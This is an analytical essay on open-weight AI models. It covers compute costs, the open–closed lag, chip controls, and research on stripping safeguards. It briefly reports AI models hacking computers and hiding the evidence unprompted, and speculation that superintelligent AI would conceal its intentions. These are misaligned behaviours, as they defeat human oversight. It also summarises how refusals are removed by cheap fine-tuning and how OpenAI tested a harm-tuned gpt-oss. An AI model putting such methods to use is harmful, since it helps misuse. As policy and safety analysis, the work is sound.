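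Anyone who copies a model's weights still needs machines to run them. Holding the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 at one byte each takes at least fifteen data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece, not counting memory for the calculations. At half a byte each, eight chips are enough, which is one large server. Such a server cost several hundred thousand dollars in 2025. A university or a hospital group could buy one. Smaller users could rent time on one from a cloud company, but the company could refuse to serve them.

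The number of copies each organisation can run also matters. If a company has a million of these chips and a university has fifteen, and both run the same model at one byte per parameter, the university can run one copy and the company about 67,000. The university is better off than it was with none, but its power is still far from equal to the company's.

Zuckerberg reassured readers that large institutions could hold small bad actors in check because they have more computing power. If that is right, it answers the worry about a terrorist with a downloaded model, but it also undermines the hope that downloaded models will restrain a government or company that turns dangerous, because that institution would have the same advantage over small good actors.

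Howard expected ordinary people to pool their hardware. He noted in 2023 that the world's gaming machines had more computing capacity than its AI machines, and suggested that gamers could train models together over the internet. The company Prime Intellect made some progress towards this in 2024, when it trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents, but it used data-centre chips, and Kimi K3 is 280 times as large. Even running Kimi K3 on gaming cards would be awkward, because a card with 24 gigabytes of memory holds less than 1 per cent of the model. About 117 home computers would have to pass results to one another for each word it generated.

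Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, had objected early on that "open" in AI was often more a marketing term than a technical description. They argued that even the most open systems leave large companies in control of the resources needed to build AI from scratch and run it at scale. AI Frontiers defends openness but concedes much of this, accepting that if progress depends mainly on ever larger training runs, only a few rich firms can build frontier models, and they may share them only for a time. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that the cost of training sets open models apart from open-source software such as Linux, which volunteers can improve at home in their spare time.

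Scott Alexander, who attacked OpenAI's openness in 2015, now finds open weights less dangerous than he feared, because people who download a model can use it but can't build the next one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explains that he had imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who had it to become a leading laboratory. The same limit also makes open weights a weaker defence against monopoly.

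Open models also trail the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that in July 2026 the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). How much this gap matters depends on what people use the models for.

In an ordinary market, an older model can still limit suppliers' power. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection AI, puts three providers' combined share of US companies' paid AI traffic at roughly 88 per cent. If one of the three doubled its prices or banned criticism of its owner, a customer could switch to a free model that was slightly worse. Ramakrishnan's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026) calls this option a "credible right to exit" and argues that it limits what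 suppliers can charge and demand, even though open models never catch up. This check on power is real and doesn't require every customer to leave or to own a server, since many companies can compete to host the same open model.

Open weights protect customers from their suppliers much better than they protect citizens from a group prepared to use force, because in a struggle for control of a state, having models six months behind the leading laboratories' could be decisive. The lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the laboratories begin to advance twice as quickly, a model six months behind will be as outdated as one a year behind used to be.

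### Many defenders and outside inspectors

Howard responds to the worry about bad actors by arguing that most people aren't bad. If experts in computer security and biological weapons all have powerful AI, he expects them to notice and counter more threats than a handful of employees at one company would. Microsoft (2026) and other companies made the same argument in an open letter in July, adding that a few closed models create "single points of failure". The argument is plausible for software, where different teams look for flaws in different places and one team's fix can protect everybody.

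The argument for openness is weaker where nobody can fix the problem, as Shevlane and Dafoe had warned. Biologists with access to the same model may find many ways to hurt people and still have no vaccine.

Buterin accepts that defences have to exist before anyone can distribute them, and he illustrates the kind he means with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Sewer monitors detect the virus early, cheap pocket devices find it in people's breath, and filters clean the air in most buildings. The outbreak fades after two months because about 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

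A rough calculation shows why this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of infected people then stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks. These measures would work even if nobody knew who made the virus or which model helped. But installing filters in millions of buildings would take years, while a model takes hours to download. Buterin's programme is a good reason to build defences quickly, but it gives little support to releasing a dangerous biological model before they exist.

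Supporters of openness reply that biology has other barriers, and the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists practical skill, laboratory access, materials and the screening of DNA orders. The evidence on novices suggests that better advice may lower the skill barrier.

Open weights also let outsiders check the model itself for faults. A hospital can test a model on its own patients' records without sending them to a supplier, and keep using exactly the version it tested. AI Frontiers lists hidden faults that an auditor could look for, such as a tendency to repeat foreign propaganda or to put secret entry points into computer code. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) maintains that open models aren't inherently less secure than closed ones. That is reasonable for a bank that wants dependable software, but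 it doesn't address misuse, because a thief can use the same dependable model.

Inspection also doesn't require publishing the model, since developers could give vetted auditors access, as Seger and colleagues proposed. The auditors would miss some faults that a curious student might have found, but if they found a very serious one, the developer could still withdraw the model.

### Between open and closed

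In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject the idea that AI must be either open or closed. A different part of the case for openness still applies to each option in between.

Audited closed access keeps most of the benefit of scrutiny. AI Frontiers suggests that the government could, if necessary, require developers of frontier models to obtain an outside evaluation, share the results with public institutes and record their reasons before release. This would be a condition of openness by default, and the developer would still make the decision. Defenders would get an early warning, but a developer could record its disagreement with an alarming report and release the model anyway. Audits also do little about concentrated power unless the auditors can inspect how the company uses the model.

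Delayed open release still lets customers leave a provider. OpenAI already does something similar. AI Frontiers reports that the company approved its open gpt-oss models in 2025 partly because they were less capable than its best closed models, and it released the stronger GPT-5 two days later. Delay helps if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. It doesn't help against threats that have no remedy, and it leaves the newest capabilities with the few companies that Howard distrusted.

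Shared public control addresses concentrated power most directly. For example, several countries or branches of government could have to approve how anyone used the strongest models. But whoever captured the approving body would gain the concentrated power it was meant to deny everyone. Howard makes the same objection to a licensing board.

Buterin's proposal partly avoids this problem because it shares the power to stop AI without giving anyone the power to direct it. He would start with legal liability for users, companies that build and host AI, and owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them all a reason to improve security. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international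 bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army.

The scheme exempts laptops, and someone who seized control of the signatures could halt AI but not use it against the population. However, any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and every major chip maker would have to take part. Although Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralisation, he would consider this global off switch. He calls such measures stopgaps because he expects what needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

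### Which models are the greater danger?

By November 2026 some of the people most afraid of AI had begun to defend open weights, or at least to treat them as a distraction. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until people can no longer contain them. He says open models aren't capable enough to start this process and their users lack the computing power for it, while the closed laboratories have both the best models and the chips. He therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, and sees no need to ban open weights for that purpose. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open models, which gives him a commercial interest in this conclusion.

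There is evidence for the argument's claim about closed laboratories. In November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast since October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI. invertedpassion (2026), summarising the finding in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, warns that Anthropic withheld important data and had a reason to make its progress look fast, because it was about to sell shares to the public. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, with less and less human oversight. She thinks this is reckless because models have already hacked computers and hidden the evidence without anyone asking them to.

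How soon this becomes dangerous is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, is unconvinced, and recalls that the main risks in the debates of 2023 and 2024, which also threatened open models, did not arrive on schedule. He is right about those forecasts, but the risks could still arrive later.

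The laboratories' leaders have partly accepted the concern. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes two statements from 30 November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far AI surpasses people. These measures are voluntary, and danielms expects companies to restrain themselves only if somebody threatens them.

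*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* had made nearly the opposite complaint in February. Its author, who generally supports open source, pointed out that Amodei wrote almost 20,000 words on the coming dangers in "The Adolescence of Technology" without mentioning open models. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, left them out too. Many of the defences Amodei proposed are safeguards that no longer work once someone has downloaded the model.

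Kokotajlo had replied to an earlier version of this criticism. He thought that by the time a small laboratory released something really dangerous, perhaps in 2028, governments and companies would have an "army of superintelligences" that could find terrorists and limit the damage from their weapons. The essay answers that AI already gives some help with biological weapons, while the army doesn't exist. This defence would also need something close to Bostrom's global surveillance, which other countries would resist and which Amodei himself regards as a path to tyranny.

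Alexander would wait for a warning, because he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks governments will act after the first small disaster. He would spend political effort first on superintelligent AI, which he thinks would hide its intentions until it could win. He admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so AI might go from harmless to catastrophic without a small attack in between. Another weakness of his plan is that a ban after the first disaster can't recall models people have already downloaded.

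danielms and the February essay can both be right, because danielms is writing about what to stop first and the essay about what any plan must eventually include. Their real disagreement with Kokotajlo is over whether people can rely on the closed laboratories' lead. If those laboratories stay far ahead and use their AI responsibly, they have time to prepare for whatever open models make possible. If they lose control of it or use it to take power, a large lead means that nobody else has anything comparable with which to resist.

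## 2025: DeepSeek and the falling price of a given capability

Whether anyone can rely on the closed laboratories' lead depends partly on how long it lasts, and in January 2025 many people decided that it was shorter than they had assumed. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024. On 20 January it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason by writing out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had shown the first model of this kind, o1-preview, four months earlier and had kept the method secret. R1 did about as well as the finished o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek published both its weights and a description of the method. On 27 January NVIDIA, whose chips most AI developers use, lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value.

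### What 5.6 million dollars paid for

Investors were reacting largely to the training cost DeepSeek gave in V3's technical report, which was 5.576 million dollars. At the time, American companies were planning to spend many billions on data centres.

DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800 chips, a type that NVIDIA designed to comply with American export limits. The final training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or a little under two months, and DeepSeek calculated its cost using an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour. The company disclosed that this figure left out its earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. If each chip cost 30,000 dollars, 2,048 of them would cost about 61 million dollars, not including the building to house them. R1's additional training was also extra, and DeepSeek later put its cost at 294,000 dollars, again for the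 computing alone.

A new company with 5.6 million dollars could not, therefore, have produced V3. The popular comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to 100 million dollars, is unreliable too, because outsiders don't know what that sum includes. Comparing the computation used is fairer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and V3 took 3.3 × 10^24. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, V3 scores 133 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. So in the 21 months between them, the computation needed to train a model at least as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of more than six, or nearly threefold a year.

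That was roughly what people in the industry expected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the same month that costs had been falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was in line with that trend. He had a commercial reason to play down a competitor, but the figures support his claim. The surprise was that a Chinese company working under export controls had kept up with the trend.

R1 did more than V3 to change views of how long a leading model stays ahead. GPT-4 had stayed ahead of every open model for over a year, but o1's lead lasted only months. DeepSeek also published a description of its training method that other developers could follow. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. This method needs far fewer worked examples written by people than many had supposed.

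However, a model can match a rival's test scores without being as useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper has a point when it contrasts R1 with Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which in the summer of 2026 could do many of the programming jobs that earn Anthropic its money.

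### Why the price falls

Part of the fall in price comes from hardware. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Developers also find algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result. In image recognition, these halved the computing needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Chips cut the cost by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.5, and because these gains multiply, the combined cut is about 3.6-fold a year.

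Actual prices fit this calculation well. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what that model had cost two years before, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. Together with better chips, that lowers the cost fourfold a year, the figure Amodei gave.

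V3 is an example of how a better algorithm can reduce computation. Most of its 671 billion parameters are divided into many separate groups, called experts, and it uses only about 37 billion parameters for each piece of text. It therefore needs about as much computation as a much smaller model, though anyone running it still needs enough memory for all 671 billion parameters.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, saves later developers the cost of discovering how to produce the same abilities. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples and fine-tuned six existing small models on them, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. For one medium-sized model, this worked better than the kind of training used for R1. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling closed American models without permission.

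Developers also make models smaller on purpose. Training a small model on more text can make up for some of its lack of size. The extra training is a one-time cost, while the smaller size makes every answer cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times as much as a well-known rule from that year recommends. The rule was meant to give the best model for a given training budget, but companies with millions of users and people with only a laptop care more about how much computing power the model needs to run.

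Competition then forces sellers to pass the savings on to buyers. Epoch put R1's price at its release at a thirtieth of o1's. Some of that difference must have been OpenAI's profit margin, which a rival can undercut without any technical advance.

### From 100 million dollars to 1 million

If a capability costs 100 million dollars to create when it first appears, and that cost falls by a factor of r each year, the cost reaches 1 million dollars after log 100 / log r years. This takes 4.2 years if r is 3 and two years if r is 10.

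| Years since first appearance | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $100,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $10,000 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $1,000 |

A rich criminal group could afford the million dollars. A lone individual with 10,000 dollars would have to wait more than eight years at the slower rate, or four at the faster one. Training costs are estimated to fall by a factor of three or four a year, so the slower column is more accurate for anyone who wants to build a model from scratch.

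The price of using a model falls faster. Epoch's researchers found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest falls were recent and may not last. These prices are per unit of text, and reasoning models produce much more text per question, so the price of a finished job has fallen less.

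*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, gives more recent figures for finished jobs. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost 15.17 dollars per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost 6.12 dollars. Opus 4.5 cost 12.50 dollars, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months after it, cost 28 cents. A 2.5-fold fall and a 45-fold fall over similar periods can't both reflect the pace of technology. These are advertised prices, so they also depend on how much profit each company wants. The reason hardly matters to an attacker, who can make 44 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

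Someone who wants to avoid every supplier can run a model at home. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The largest open models catch up sooner but are far too big for such a card.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why falling costs needn't eventually give everyone equally capable AI. The *access effect* is that reaching a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can do it. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys a better model each year, which also benefits those with the largest budgets.

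Suppose a laboratory can spend $1 billion on training, a company $10 million and an enthusiast $100,000, and the cost of a given capability falls threefold a year. A model that takes the laboratory's whole budget today will be within the company's budget in 4.2 years and the enthusiast's in 8.4. By the time the company can afford it, though, the laboratory's $1 billion will buy a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start, so the company will still be behind.

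This is why the biggest spenders will usually be the first to develop new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Unless they test thoroughly, they may not notice a dangerous capability until a malicious user finds it after release. But an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, so a small university group could be the first to build a dangerous specialised tool in biology.

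Training budgets have grown. GPT-3 cost about 4.6 million dollars in 2020, far less than GPT-4 three years later. If the imaginary laboratory triples its spending, it reaches its next capability a year sooner. The company and the enthusiast still get there on the same date as before, because that date depends on their own budgets. Higher spending at the frontier therefore lengthens the warning by starting it earlier. The benefit shrinks if followers can learn from the leader's results or distil its models.

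The example also assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. Open release makes that assumption false, so the figures of 4.2 and 8.4 years no longer apply. People can use such a model as soon as someone who can afford to train one decides to publish it.

A lead in AI is worth less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best system today has almost no advantage over an old one. Suppose a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, and an ordinary model can already find every serious flaw in a waterworks' software. The leading laboratory's newer model would find no others, although the laboratory could run many more copies and search many more systems at once. Apart from that advantage in scale, safety would depend on whether the waterworks could repair the flaws.

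### How researchers measure the lag

In practice, open models catch up with closed ones in months, because their developers have more than a hundredth of OpenAI's money and can copy both the methods used to build closed models and the answers those models give. Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests and counting the months between an open model's release and that of the closed model it matches.

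Epoch has a computer security index as well as its general one, and used it in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's estimate also concerns cyber skills. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a single open model.

| Source | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
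| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, tests through most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a match, because much the same test scores can give different lags. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates its index many times from random samples of the results. In its general estimate for 2026, an open model has caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If it must instead have the higher score in Epoch's main calculation, the average lag rises from four months to six. Measured in points, the gap averages 8. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since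 September 2024, so 8 points represent almost seven months of progress.

Estimates of the lag also depend on which dates are compared. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160, which puts it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch counted back from October and got six to seven months. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, so by AISI's method it trailed GPT-5.4 by at most five and a half months. AISI's method better shows how much time defenders had, while Epoch's better shows how far behind an open-weight user is now.

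AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as models released four months earlier. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. A model may also fail to finish because it loses track of a long task, not because it lacks hacking skill. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so success in one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

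These measurements cover past models, which limits their use as forecasts. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. Nobody could know in July how long an open model would take to match those two. By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly reached GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cyber index but was 5 points short of Mythos Preview, and the frontier score had risen to 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

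Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. Developers can train towards a test whose questions they have seen, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on a public set of programming problems, against 81 for GPT-5.5. On a private test, in which models rewrote a program in another programming language, it scored 42 against 78. The wider gap may be partly because the private test is harder and separates models better. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, and on the private test CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

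The true gap between open and closed models may be wider than the published figures because closed laboratories don't release everything they have. AISI's figures also slightly overstate the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as a determined attacker would. On balance, the published figures probably understate the lag in general ability. The cyber figures seem more reliable because AISI and CAISI separately estimated a lag of four months, but both estimates rely on short tasks.

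It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell and Epoch's general ones rose slightly, but the two sets cover different skills and periods. Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, such as reasoning, and others then work out what it did. They estimate that open models have caught up in half the time in each successive cycle, but they have only three cycles to go on and chose different tests for each. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* measured how long open models took to reach fixed levels of accuracy on one benchmark, and is also limited by a shortage of data.

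### What a few months are good for

In 2025 Helen Toner coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Pilz, Heim and Brown had similarly written in 2023 that society's defences against a spreading capability depend on how long the capability takes to reach malicious people.

The length of the buffer depends on how an attacker gets the capability. On recent figures, if a closed model gains a hacking skill this month, a downloadable model will have it in four to seven months. If Epoch's finding about consumer hardware holds for hacking, a model with that skill will run on a gaming graphics card within about a year. Training an equally good model from scratch will stay expensive for several years, but few attackers need to do that.

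Four months is enough time to repair a web browser that updates itself, but far too little for much of the equipment that keeps a country running. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that operators of power and water systems may leave software unrepaired for years or even decades, because the machines can't stop or because the supplier has gone out of business. They describe an attack that makes digital thermostats switch on and off together until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

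Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They conclude that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and against infrastructure, and that states should therefore keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They base their plan on nuclear nonproliferation. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, license each sale, send inspectors to check their location, and have the chips disable themselves if moved across a forbidden border. Laboratories would guard their weights like military secrets and block dangerous requests. They dismiss a policy without such restrictions, including the continued open release of advanced American models, as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy".

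They chose chips because chips are physical objects and because computing power predicts a model's performance very well, with a correlation of over 95 per cent. But the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. If something takes 10,000 chips today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take about 120 in four years. A satellite can spot a building that holds 10,000 chips, but 120 fit into fifteen servers in a back room. Toner's objection that enforcement would have to reach ever smaller actors follows from this arithmetic.

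Hendrycks and colleagues say that controls built into chips don't have to be perfect to be useful, and that years of delay could be very valuable. But chip controls don't deal with published weights, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek publicly released R1's weights. For nonproliferation to work, China's government would have to stop its developers from publishing dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it has a reason to, because no great power wants terrorists to have such weapons.

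The two approaches overlap. Toner would accept some delay, and Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies that favour defenders spread freely. They differ over harms that nobody can repair within the buffer. For these, Toner's approach risks leaving people exposed when the buffer ends, while strict controls would delay that exposure but become increasingly intrusive. Pilz, Heim and Brown take a position between the two. They want governments to prepare defences for most capabilities and restrict the few that heavily favour attackers. With open models, this works only if someone recognises such a capability in a closed model and acts before an equivalent can be downloaded, which at present means within a few months.

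## 2025 to 2026: Testing and safeguarding models that anyone can modify

An open model that catches up with a closed one has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads it can remove those refusals. Developers and researchers have therefore had to work out how dangerous a model becomes after someone changes it, and whether any safeguard can withstand modification.

### Removing refusals

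The first demonstrations that a model's safeguards could be removed date from October 2023. As Hadley (2026) recounts in *Guardrails Under Test*, one group of researchers removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model with a few dollars of paid fine-tuning. Another spent less than 200 dollars modifying an open model with 70 billion parameters, which then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests.

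By May 2026, removing a model's guardrails took minutes, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Many people don't need to do it themselves, because they can download models that others have modified. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models modified with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Weak safeguards don't seem limited to certain developers' models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers managed to tamper with all 21 of the popular open models they tested.

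Removing refusals can make a model somewhat worse at other tasks, and Hadley thinks the result is less certain for the largest models. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, found that the difference in dangerous capabilities between original and modified models grew with size, across models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Removing a small model's refusals makes little difference because the model couldn't have given much help anyway.

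Casper and colleagues point out that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

### OpenAI trains a model for harm

A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish can badly misjudge the risk. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well in biology scored higher than the company's rough estimate for human experts.

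That copy came from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues that OpenAI published in August 2025. Before gpt-oss was released, the researchers wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it, because OpenAI could do little about it afterwards. They imagined an attacker who understood AI training and could spend over a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version on specialist biology material and taught it to make better use of a web browser. They trained another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and OpenAI released neither version.

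They compared the results with those of o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI. In biology, they also compared them with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons | One point better | About equal to the best |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better |
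| Written questions on the stages of an attack | Worse | About equal |
| Solving problems in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

The extra training made a large difference in biology, partly because it removed the refusals, and almost none in hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Training on a few hundred puzzles did little to correct these general weaknesses.

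OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on two questions, set out in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The company's internal safety group concluded that even OpenAI's own best methods hadn't done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

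The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same harmful training. The answer to the first question is less certain because OpenAI was judging its own product, used a fairly small set of training data, and didn't try adding back the biology material it had left out of the original training. Attackers will also be able to use methods invented after August 2025 on the same released weights.

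The second question is a test of marginal risk. Such tests have a common weakness, because the baseline rises with every release and small increases can add up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a fixed limit, but the company sets it itself and other developers don't have to adopt it. Wallace and colleagues also expect that even small open models may reach that threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

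### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the withheld knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The researchers first searched the training text for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. About 8 per cent of documents contained at least two of these terms. In the strict version of the filter, they discarded all of these documents. In the milder version, they had a small AI model check some of the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing they used for training.

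The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered or unfiltered text, and tested them on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, when guessing should score 25. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

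The researchers then retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the science they had missed, in up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The models substantially resisted this retraining throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text didn't give the models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the best rival method.

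The earlier standard was very low, however. This retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost 68 dollars if each chip rented for 2 dollars an hour, and anyone who can run 10,000 steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material than running the training. Their 24,000 documents came from a research project that had spent over 200,000 dollars making its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

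A user can also give the model the missing knowledge. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the way a model processes dangerous subjects, stopped them from using the passage. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without an AI. That is less reassuring if the person is a novice, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult documents.

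The results may not carry over to the strongest models, which are hundreds of times larger and might infer some missing facts from harmless text. How thoroughly a developer filters the data also matters. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half but found no clear effect when it compared gpt-oss with a similar model. The remaining data may have been enough for the model to learn the subject.

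Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and comes from a small share of documents. A model can learn to write, program and do arithmetic without reading about dangerous viruses. Hacking draws much more on general programming skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the program does and how it might fail, and it needs the same understanding to write or repair one. A developer who filtered out that knowledge would have a poor programming assistant, of little use to defenders. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering.

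Filtering has a drawback even in biology. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of useful knowledge because those subjects overlap too much with the material they had filtered out. So a vaccine researcher might find a filtered model much less helpful than an ordinary one.

### Sixteen open problems

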